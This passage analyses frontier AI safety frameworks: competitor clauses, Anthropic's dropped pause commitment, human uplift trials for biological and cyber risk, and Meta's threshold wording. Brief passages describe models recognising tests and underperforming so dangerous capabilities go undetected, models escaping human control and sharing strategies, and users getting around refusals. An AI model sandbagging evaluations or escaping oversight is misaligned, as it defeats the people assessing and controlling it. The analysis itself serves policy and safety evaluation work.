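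The condition about overall risk is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI would apply it after the rival's model had already raised the risk. In the example, 140 successes is a sixth more than 120 but nearly three times 50. OpenAI gives no figure for "meaningfully". The requirement to stay above the rival constrains OpenAI more. If every developer followed it, none could fall below the least careful one, and two developers could not take turns undercutting each other. However, OpenAI could still end up just above a very careless rival.

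Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival lab had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". That fairly describes the direction of the change, but the clause on rival releases concerns the strength of safeguards, and OpenAI would still need stronger ones than the rival's. OpenAI had no model at the Critical level in April 2025, but it placed Astra there in September 2026, so the clause could now apply to an actual model.

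OpenAI has another, less noticed way to take competitors into account. Before any deployment of a High or Critical model, its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other developers' models above the same threshold and any public evidence of how well those developers safeguard them. The three conditions in section 4.3 do not apply to this step, so a rival's weak safeguards could make an ordinary approval easier without a public acknowledgement.

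Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, had no competitor clause. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it lower the recommended security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. This is easier to defend than a general clause because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download, and the money spent guarding it could protect something else. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit the same reasoning for security when the comparison is with open models. According to Williams and colleagues, it is less clear whether companies may use it for other safety measures.

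### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has changed its position on competitors more than any other developer. In its first policy, in September 2023, it said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it broadened this condition, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

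Until 2026 these were exceptions to a firm rule. In its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which dropped the commitment. Semafor reported that the company had replaced the binary trigger with a more flexible set of responses, and that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification.

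Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, it says, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The earlier exceptions already covered it, but under version 3.0 Anthropic no longer has to identify a reckless competitor before it departs from the old standard.

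The policy now has two columns. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, including keeping protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. The second lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic has also made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Other companies' caution can therefore increase Anthropic's obligations, whereas the old competitor clause reduced them when other companies were careless. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this is true of any company and gives outsiders nothing to check.

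The weak point in the argument is the premise that the world is safer if this particular developer stays at the frontier. Perhaps it is, but every developer can say the same about itself, and if they all do, nobody pauses. To address this, Anthropic itself proposes that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. Until such a body exists, each company decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exception.

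### GovAI's case against competitor clauses

Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk as a generally sensible idea but object to using competitors as the baseline. They concede that the companies' reasoning is intuitively appealing, since strong safeguards may be expensive and protect nobody if a similar model is available with weak ones. They also suspect that companies want to avoid the expense and delay of safeguards, a motive no framework mentions. Constantin, for example, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring in 2026 at about 20%. But they note that a reputation for safety can win customers and staff and prepare a company for regulation. OpenAI accepted slower releases in its November 2026 statement, which described holding back GPT‑6.1 Astra.

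To use a competitor clause honestly, a company must first establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 while it was determining whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have only published benchmarks and press releases, which can be incomplete or flattering. It can get better evidence only if the rival agrees, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's models.

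The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. This is hard because developers keep some safeguards secret, some safeguards do not show in a model's answers, and different techniques can protect equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Overrating the rival's abilities or underrating its safeguards can lead a company to lower its own protection without good reason. If a company judged each correctly 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge both correctly only 64% of the time. Commercial pressure would probably bias the errors towards lowering protection.

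Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only in certain circumstances. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions:

| Condition | Their assessment | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know about the rival's risky model | Questionable | They may use a famous model and never hear of the more dangerous one |
| Attackers can switch to it easily | Questionable | An open-weight model may need hardware and skills that a website does not |
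| Using both models together gives no extra help | Unlikely | One model may be strong where the other is weak |

These objections are convincing for the less capable attackers that the novice thresholds concern. Someone who can't run a downloaded model gains a great deal when a popular chatbot relaxes its filters. But a well-resourced group will find and run the best model available, so the first two conditions probably hold for it.

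The number of accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million and one with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. A rival with 10 million users and weak safeguards harms 10 people, and a larger company with 100 million users and strong safeguards also harms 10. If the larger company weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises from 20 to 110. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and harm to users' mental health as examples. Their argument is sound, but OpenAI's clause covers only its Tracked Categories, which don't include these harms, so the examples are weaker objections to the clause than to a general policy of matching competitors.

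When the risk is loss of control, a rival's dangerous model is no substitute for one's own, because each is an additional source of danger. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control with serious results, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two such models and nearly 10% with ten, assuming that the events are independent. Escaped models might also increase the danger by exchanging code or strategies. OpenAI seems to treat training risks in this way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed documented safety arguments before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said that the company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

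Williams and colleagues worry most that the clauses let the least responsible developer set the standard for everyone. If one company drops its safeguards, others follow to avoid losing business, producing the industry-wide "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged. Other industries rarely reason like this. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut maintenance because a competitor had crashed more often. European transport regulators do compare new systems with old ones, but their principle, known by its French acronym GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good as the best existing practice, whereas a competitor clause uses the worst as its baseline. The nearest parallel is in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a virus that several already hold adds relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

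The clauses may also create legal trouble. A company that puts a safeguard in place and later removes it will find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Arguing that the harm would have happened anyway will not always help either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the fatal disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the dust from that mine made no difference, yet courts in some countries would hold all five owners liable.

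They conclude that nobody should accept competitor baselines as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They leave detailed rules to later briefs and to further work by companies, industry bodies and policymakers. Their objections do suggest restricting competitor baselines to open-weight models. This would avoid most of the evidence problems, because anyone can test such a model, it has few hidden safeguards, and its owner cannot withdraw it. The company would still have to show that attackers know about the open-weight model, can run it, and would gain nothing from having the company's model as well.

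## Measuring how much a model adds

After choosing a baseline, a company has to measure how well people perform under it and how much better they perform with the model. The direct way is to run an experiment with volunteers. That takes weeks and a lot of money, so developers mostly rely on cheaper substitutes. Any of these methods can miss an increase in risk.

### How an uplift study works

The researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat scenario, such as students with hardly any laboratory experience if the company is worried about novices. They divide the participants into a treatment group, or arm, with access to the model and a control arm without it.

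Researchers must assign participants to the arms at random. If volunteers could choose, those who picked the model might also be the better scientists, and the researchers would credit the model with skills its users already had. Random assignment can still produce unequal arms, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap chance is likely to produce.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a substitute task, such as safe laboratory work that takes similar skills or a written plan that experts grade. Every substitute leaves something out. A written plan doesn't test whether its author could carry it out, and work in a well-stocked laboratory doesn't test whether someone could get the equipment. The task's difficulty also matters, because if nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, the groups with and without the model will get similar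 results however much the model helps.

The researchers also need an outcome measure, such as how many people finish, how long they take, or how much partial progress they make. Finishing is closest to the harm a framework addresses, but counting only finishers treats someone who failed at the last step like someone who never started. Graders shouldn't know which arm of the study produced the work they mark.

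AI can reach a control arm in other ways besides AI answers in search results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that volunteers can also use chatbots at home in the evening and may talk to people in other arms. Any of this helps the control arm, so the model appears to add less than it does.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone at the bench in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using non-pathogenic materials.

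An independent statistician assigned 77 people to the arm with language models and 76 to the arm with only the internet. The control arm could use search engines, textbooks and video sites, but the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI answers in search results. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, so they had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to an arm. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm each participant was in.

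Participants in the treatment arm could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. These models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, in the last weeks of the trial.

The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62.

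Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models, with higher success rates on four of the five, although no difference was statistically significant in the full group. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, and those with the models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps within four of the tasks. A larger share of the group with the models reached each step except the final one in assembling DNA, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers.

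Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that language models help at all at 85.5%. This estimate uses far more of the data than the main outcome, but they chose the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one.

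Participants in both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Two-fifths of the treatment arm never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They warn against treating their result as a worst case, since more practised users might benefit more from the same models.

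The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026. The best evidence about novices doing laboratory work therefore concerns models that developers have since replaced several times.

### Why a null result does not prove a null effect

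The rates of 5.2% and 6.6% do not show that the models add nothing. The control arm's rate implies about five successes among 77 people. If the models had doubled everyone's chances, the expected number in the treatment arm would have been about ten, and luck could easily hide a difference between five and ten. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by the organisation that ran the trial, also stresses how wide the intervals are.

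Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates in the two arms, the normal approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *z*₁ depends on how strict the test is and *z*₂ on the desired power. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level has *z*₁ = 1.96, and 80% power has *z*₂ = 0.84. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

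- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868 = 0.1762
- (0.132 − 0.066)² = 0.004356
- *n* = 7.84 × 0.1762 ÷ 0.004356 ≈ 317

A trial would thus need about 320 people per arm, or 640 in total, compared with the 153 who took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement (*z*₁ = 1.645). This lowers the requirement to about 250 people per arm, still more than three times the number they had. Detecting a 1.4-fold increase from 6.6% would take about 1,300 per arm even with the one-sided test.

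The trial was large enough for the results its organisers expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per arm give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks turned out to be much harder than either group expected. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

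A company that wants to show that its model falls below a bar should look at the top of the interval. Suppose the bar is a doubling of success (where to set it is a separate decision). An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 times includes a doubling, so it can't show that the model falls below that bar. It could show that the model falls below a bar of three times, but only for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these.

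In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from their own attempt to run volunteers through a protocol. They argue that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Detailed description is useful, and tracking 22 steps revealed more about the models' help than the nine people who finished. But a developer with a capability threshold does face a go/no-go decision, and without an estimate and a range it can interpret a detailed description however it likes.

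### Trials on paper and on screen

Most earlier trials did not involve laboratory work. In 2024, OpenAI and the US research institute RAND each compared people with and without a language model on planning or research tasks, and neither found a statistically significant gain.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that models greatly improved novices' accuracy on difficult biology problems. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did their task in only one of the two conditions. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% with only the internet to over 17% with the models. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices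 as 4.16 times more accurate with models, but that figure is an odds ratio.

Both this study and the laboratory trial used models from around mid-2025, so newer models can't explain the different results. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them, so a participant could do well on many questions by passing on a model's answer. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the physical work. A company that measured uplift only with on-screen tests could overestimate how much a novice gains in a laboratory, and one that used only laboratory tests could overlook how much models help with planning.

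On one of the eight sets, a long virology problem, the models made no clear difference. People with them averaged 0.534, and people without them averaged 0.582. Both groups had received the key published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues think this changed the task from finding the right literature to reading it. The comparison has other flaws, including a missing part of the instructions and some refusals by the models. Still, it shows how giving the control group a document that a real novice would struggle to find can hide some of a model's uplift.

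### Developers' own trials

Few developers run trials with people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies, of which only Anthropic had reported such a trial. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests. The table lists trials from its 2025 and 2026 cards.

| Task and model | People with the model | Control group | Result |
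|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for acquiring a biological weapon, Claude, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Basic internet | Notable uplift, as Zhang and colleagues describe it |
| Written virology protocol, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 5.6 critical failures on average with the model |
| Written virology protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6, internet only | 6.6 critical failures on average with the model |
| Written virology protocol, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 | The same 6 | 4.3 critical failures on average with the model, significantly better than the control group |
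| Plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 10 | None | No plan that graders found both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Defence against an engineered crop disease, Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 5 teams | None without the model | Graders couldn't reliably tell teams with specialists from teams without |

The virology trial for Mythos Preview is the closest thing to an uplift study with 2026 models. Biologists with PhD-level training and no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult procedure that was already in the literature. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would ruin the whole procedure. No one produced a complete protocol. Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability was an average of fewer than 1.8 of these critical failures in the group with the model.

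That benchmark is a fixed level and ignores the control group. If the people without the model had averaged nine critical errors, a fall to 4.3 would be a large uplift but still miss the benchmark. The trial also tested trained biologists, whereas Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. Biologists who can already write half of a protocol may gain less from the model than novices, or they may gain more because they can spot its mistakes.

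The results with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show how much small trials can vary. Participants using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.6 group had three days to complete their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four. Whether chance or the schedule caused the difference, it was about as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

Comparing average scores takes fewer people than comparing counts of successes. For two averages, the number per arm is 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² ÷ *δ*², where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *δ* is the difference to detect. If the standard deviation were two failures (an invented figure), detecting a difference of three would take about seven people per arm, and detecting a difference of one would take about 63. A company can therefore detect a large change with groups of six to twelve, but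 it can't rule out a moderate one.

The crop-disease exercise used specialists as its comparison group. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had only general microbiologists, and all five had the model and an expert in using it. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic shares the organisers' view that the model largely closed the gap in expertise. The only evidence about how the teams would have done without the model is that seven of the nine participants who gave a view rated the task impossible without it. A trial like this can show that generalists perform like specialists when both have the model, but it would need a group without the model to show how far they would have got by themselves.

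### When nobody runs a trial

Most judgements about a model rest on methods that have no control group. The most common is expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model and report how much it helped them. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked over a dozen experts to rate that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight that only a few world-leading experts could offer). The median was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic regards a median of 2 as a meaningful signal for its known-weapons threshold. For novel weapons, it looks for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three.

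Each expert has to guess what they could have done without the model, and the guess may be wrong. Experts may also see little help in an answer that would save a beginner months. On the other hand, they catch errors that would lead beginners to a dead end, as Anthropic observed in its September tests. With a small panel, the result can also depend on which experts are asked. Of the chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two placed it at the level of a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

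The decision about novel weapons depends heavily on these ratings. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, notes that the finding rests mostly on the model's failures in red-teaming, where it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Anthropic mostly tested an earlier version without safeguards, and acknowledges that some of these weaknesses may be worse in that version. If so, the released model could be more useful than the one tested. In June 2026, Anthropic had already called its below-threshold finding for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

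In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, specialists at SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, judged that OpenAI's model gave experts meaningful help, although people still had to contribute because the model's judgement was limited. This finding is about experts, so it can't show that a company's model is below a threshold for help to novices.

A cheaper method compares the model's test scores with those of human experts. On a test of practical virology knowledge, experts average 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A high score is easy to interpret as a warning, but a score below the experts' does not rule out uplift. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.253 with the models, which was below the experts' 0.325 but better than novices with only the internet.

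Refusals can also lower a score. When SecureBio ran that molecular biology test on a pre-release model, the model scored 56.2%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. Claude Opus 4 did better than that model on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. A tester who counts refusals as wrong answers will rate such a model as weak, although a user who gets around the refusals would have the stronger assistant.

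OpenAI has also tested whether a model's own ideas work in practice. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* reported in December 2025 that the company had run laboratory experiments with a biosecurity start-up. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 made a common procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. This kind of test compares one procedure with another, so it can reveal a capability that written tests miss. It doesn't measure how much better any group of people would do with the model's help, and a failure on one procedure would be weak evidence about others.

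Other evaluations aim to show that a capability is absent, as in the first stage of Meta's 2025 process. Such a test needs no volunteers, but a company has to choose the right step of the attack and give the model a fair chance at it. One of Anthropic's tests asks whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, which is below even the lower level of concern. But Anthropic doubts that the automatic scoring reflects real success, since it may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. The company plans to retire the test. A company that relied on it could conclude that a model lacks the capability when the scoring is at fault.

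A model can also be wrongly judged safe if it underperforms because it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

How a company handles inconclusive results may matter as much as its choice of test. A small, inconclusive trial would not trigger safeguards at a company that acts only on demonstrated uplift, but it would at one that acts unless its tests have ruled uplift out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took the more cautious approach in 2025, releasing new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

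### Time and cost in cyberattacks

Digital attacks are easier to measure because a model can attempt one in a simulated network without a person doing lab work. Evaluators can time how long skilled people need for the same task and calculate how much time the model saves. A common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes at a set success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, a six-month-old measurement is too low by a factor of about 2.7. A company could therefore place a new model below the threshold by reusing its predecessor's result.

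The horizon mostly reflects software work, often without anyone defending the target, and it measures what a model can do alone. To estimate uplift from it, evaluators have to compare the model's costs with a human expert's. In an invented example, an expert paid $100 an hour needs 40 hours for an attack and succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs $4,000 ÷ 0.8, or $5,000. A model's attempt costs $50 and succeeds 5% of the time, so a success takes 20 attempts on average and costs $1,000. If someone paid $100 an hour must also spend an hour checking each attempt, the cost rises to 20 × $150, or $3,000.

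A company that acts when a model halves the cost of an attack would act on the $1,000 figure but not the $3,000 one. The figures differ only in whether the attacker needs a person to check the results, a step a determined group would try to automate. The saving in time could be even larger. An expert needs a working week, while an attacker who runs 20 independent attempts at once has a 64% chance that at least one succeeds by the time they finish.

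Low success rates also make it easy to miss an ability. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing every attempt fail, and may conclude that the model can't carry out the attack. Attackers can try hundreds of times, so testers need to make closer to that many attempts. Measuring savings against an expert's wage also leaves out people who could not have hired the expert, who matter most in a novice scenario.

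## The bar a model must reach, from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

After estimating how much its model adds, a company must decide how much is enough to act on. Meta set a very high bar for its most severe level in February 2025 and replaced most of it with a lower one fourteen months later. OpenAI distinguishes its two levels, High and Critical, differently. Neither company has published a minimum size of uplift for weapons or cyberattacks, so their thresholds depend largely on how they are worded.

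### Meta's three levels in 2025

In 2025 Meta rated each model Critical, High or Moderate. A model was Critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta would then stop development and limit access to a few experts. A model was High if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry one out. Meta would not release a High model, would limit access to a core research team, and would work to reduce the risk to Moderate. A model that gave no significant uplift was Moderate, and Meta could release it.

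Meta's glossary described a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model was Critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, because the harm would not have happened but for the model.

There is a reasonable case for such a strict test at the top level. Stopping development is the most expensive step a company can take, and it does not prevent an attack that would happen anyway. The case is much weaker for cheaper measures such as filtering dangerous answers, which may be worth having even if they stop only some attackers.

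The three levels also left a gap. Suppose a new model lets novices carry out a scenario that a rival's model already lets them carry out. The new model isn't Critical, because the scenario would occur without it, and it isn't High, because Meta reserved High for models that did not enable any scenario. Meta's uplift studies gave the control group existing AI models, so if the control group has the rival's model, the new one shows no uplift and counts as Moderate. Read literally, the framework allowed Meta to release it. Meta probably didn't intend this, and its reviewers might well have refused to release the model.

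Within days, the Center for AI Policy, which wants binding safety evaluations, pointed out in *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that it was unclear whether a model could "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same.

Commentators on AI safety forums also suggested that High and Critical might be the same level. Any model that makes a scenario cheaper uniquely enables it for someone whose budget was slightly too small before, just as almost any harm can be net new at a lower price. Every model with uplift would then be Critical.

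This objection is right about scenarios with no fixed limit on cost, but it is less convincing if Meta sets the limit in advance. Some of the 2025 cyberattack scenarios required an attack to cost significantly less than the same service on the black market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals charge $100,000 to break into a certain kind of company and Meta takes "significantly less" to mean under $50,000. A model that cuts the cost to $60,000 gives uplift without enabling the scenario, so it is rated High, while a model that cuts it to $45,000 enables the scenario. But Meta gave no figure, and if its staff chose a limit of $70,000 after seeing the results, both models would enable the scenario.

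### The argument from a missing step

Meta tested one essential step of each route to a catastrophe, reasoning that nobody could cause the catastrophe with a model that did not uniquely enable that step.

Meta learns more from testing the hardest step of an attack than from testing the easier ones, and this takes less work than simulating the whole attack. Suppose an attack needs three steps, and a novice succeeds at them 40%, 30% and 0.1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.012%. A model that doubles success on the two easier steps quadruples this to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.048%, which is still only about one in 2,000.

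If the attacker hires someone who succeeds at the hard step half the time, the chance of completing the attack is 6% without the model and 24% with it. The model's help on the same two steps now adds 18 percentage points, and a company that tested only the third step would miss this increase.

Meta's reasoning also has a flaw. If its model can't get anyone through the hard step, the model has left that barrier in place. But a model can also fail to *uniquely* enable the step because another model gets people through it too, in which case the barrier is already gone and Meta's conclusion does not follow.

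If a model did get through the tested step, a provision let Meta add any remaining barriers as new scenarios and move the model from Critical to High.

This change was partly a sensible correction. A scenario covered only part of the route to a catastrophe, so a model's success in it didn't prove that the catastrophe was possible. A company that stopped development at every partial success would stop too often. The consequences of the change were also limited, because a model that moved down to High still could not be released until Meta had reduced the risk.

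However, Meta would be looking for barriers after seeing an unwelcome result, and it would have a strong commercial reason to find one. It could almost always find another, since anyone can divide a long plan into smaller steps. Meta described no matching procedure for a model rated Moderate, in which staff would look for easier routes that the scenarios had missed.

The provision also fits poorly with the rating rule. A model was Critical if it uniquely enabled "at least one" scenario, and it would still enable the first scenario after a second was added. The two passages agree only if finding another barrier means that the first scenario no longer counts as potentially sufficient for the catastrophe. In that case, Meta could disqualify any scenario a model uniquely enabled by finding something else an attacker would have to do.

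### Two equal models

Suppose that novices succeed at a dangerous task 1% of the time without AI. Two companies build equally capable models, A and B, and novices succeed 5% of the time with either model or both.

When both models are available, removing either one leaves the success rate at 5%, because people can use the other. Neither model is necessary, so neither passes the but-for test. Yet 1,000 attempts produce 50 successes instead of 10, and the additional 40 are due entirely to the two models.

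Courts face the same difficulty when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They have developed rules for such cases, and similar rules are possible for AI models. The table shows how much of the increase each rule attributes to each model, and which models a company would act on if its bar were three percentage points.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Models over the bar |
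|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each model with a world that has the other | 0 points | 0 points | Neither |
| Compare each model with those released before it, if A comes first | 4 points | 0 points | A |
| Compare each model with a world that has neither | 4 points | 4 points | Both |
| Share the increase between them | 2 points | 2 points | Neither |

Comparing each model with a world that has neither model is closest to a material-factor test, under which a model counts if it makes a real contribution, even when something else would have been enough. The two contributions add up to eight points, twice the true increase, but that doesn't matter if each company only needs to know whether its own model crosses the bar. Deciding which contributions are material is harder. If a third model raises success from 1% to 1.2%, it contributes, but a company needs a number or some precedents to decide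 whether that contribution is material.

Dividing the increase among the models avoids double counting. The usual method, called the Shapley value, takes each possible order of release, works out what each model adds when it arrives, and averages the results. It also works for unequal models. If the success rate starts at 1%, and A alone raises it to 5%, B alone to 3%, and both together to 5%, then A gets credit for three percentage points and B for one. This is a fair way to divide a bill for damages but a bad way to decide whether a model needs safeguards, because every new equal model makes each share smaller. If eight models could each raise the rate to 5% alone, each one's share would be half a point, although each would be as dangerous as if it were the only one.

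Comparing each model with a world that has neither can also fail. Suppose that A is good at planning and B is good at reading photographs of a failed experiment. Novices succeed 1% of the time with neither model or with only one, but 5% of the time with both. Each model then seems to add nothing, and the increase of four percentage points appears only in a comparison with a world that already has the other model. A careful company would make both comparisons and act on the larger result. Meta now says that it "may" study how risks arise when people split a task between its model and others.

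### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's second framework, dated 7 April 2026, replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the primary standard for the High and Critical levels, according to its change log. Meta defined the new phrase to mean that the model is "a material factor in a given outcome".

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
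| Measure at Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Significant uplift, but no scenario enabled | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Measure at High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | No significant uplift | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Measure at Moderate | Release | Deploy |

"Uniquely enable" remains in one half of the Critical level. Meta still describes such a model as an essential controlling factor but deleted the sentence about scenarios that would not occur without the model. The deletion makes the phrase less strict and less clear, since a reader can no longer tell whether a model with an equally capable rival would qualify.

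The new conditions apply to more models. A model only has to be a material factor, and "could" has replaced "would" in the table, so Meta no longer has to be confident that the contribution will happen. The Critical level now also covers danger during development, for example from a model that someone steals or that acts on its own inside the company. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceeded the most advanced ones, so a model that only equalled a rival's could fall outside the framework, although another passage included models that matched the most advanced ones. The 2026 definition includes any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a scenario.

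The change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations" is less of a retreat than it sounds, because most of it is a change of label. Under the 2025 rules, Meta would stop only if it could not mitigate the risk, and it would resume once it had "identified" adequate mitigations. Now it has to define, implement and validate them first, which is stricter. The old rules also allowed Meta to release a High model once it had brought the risk down to Moderate.

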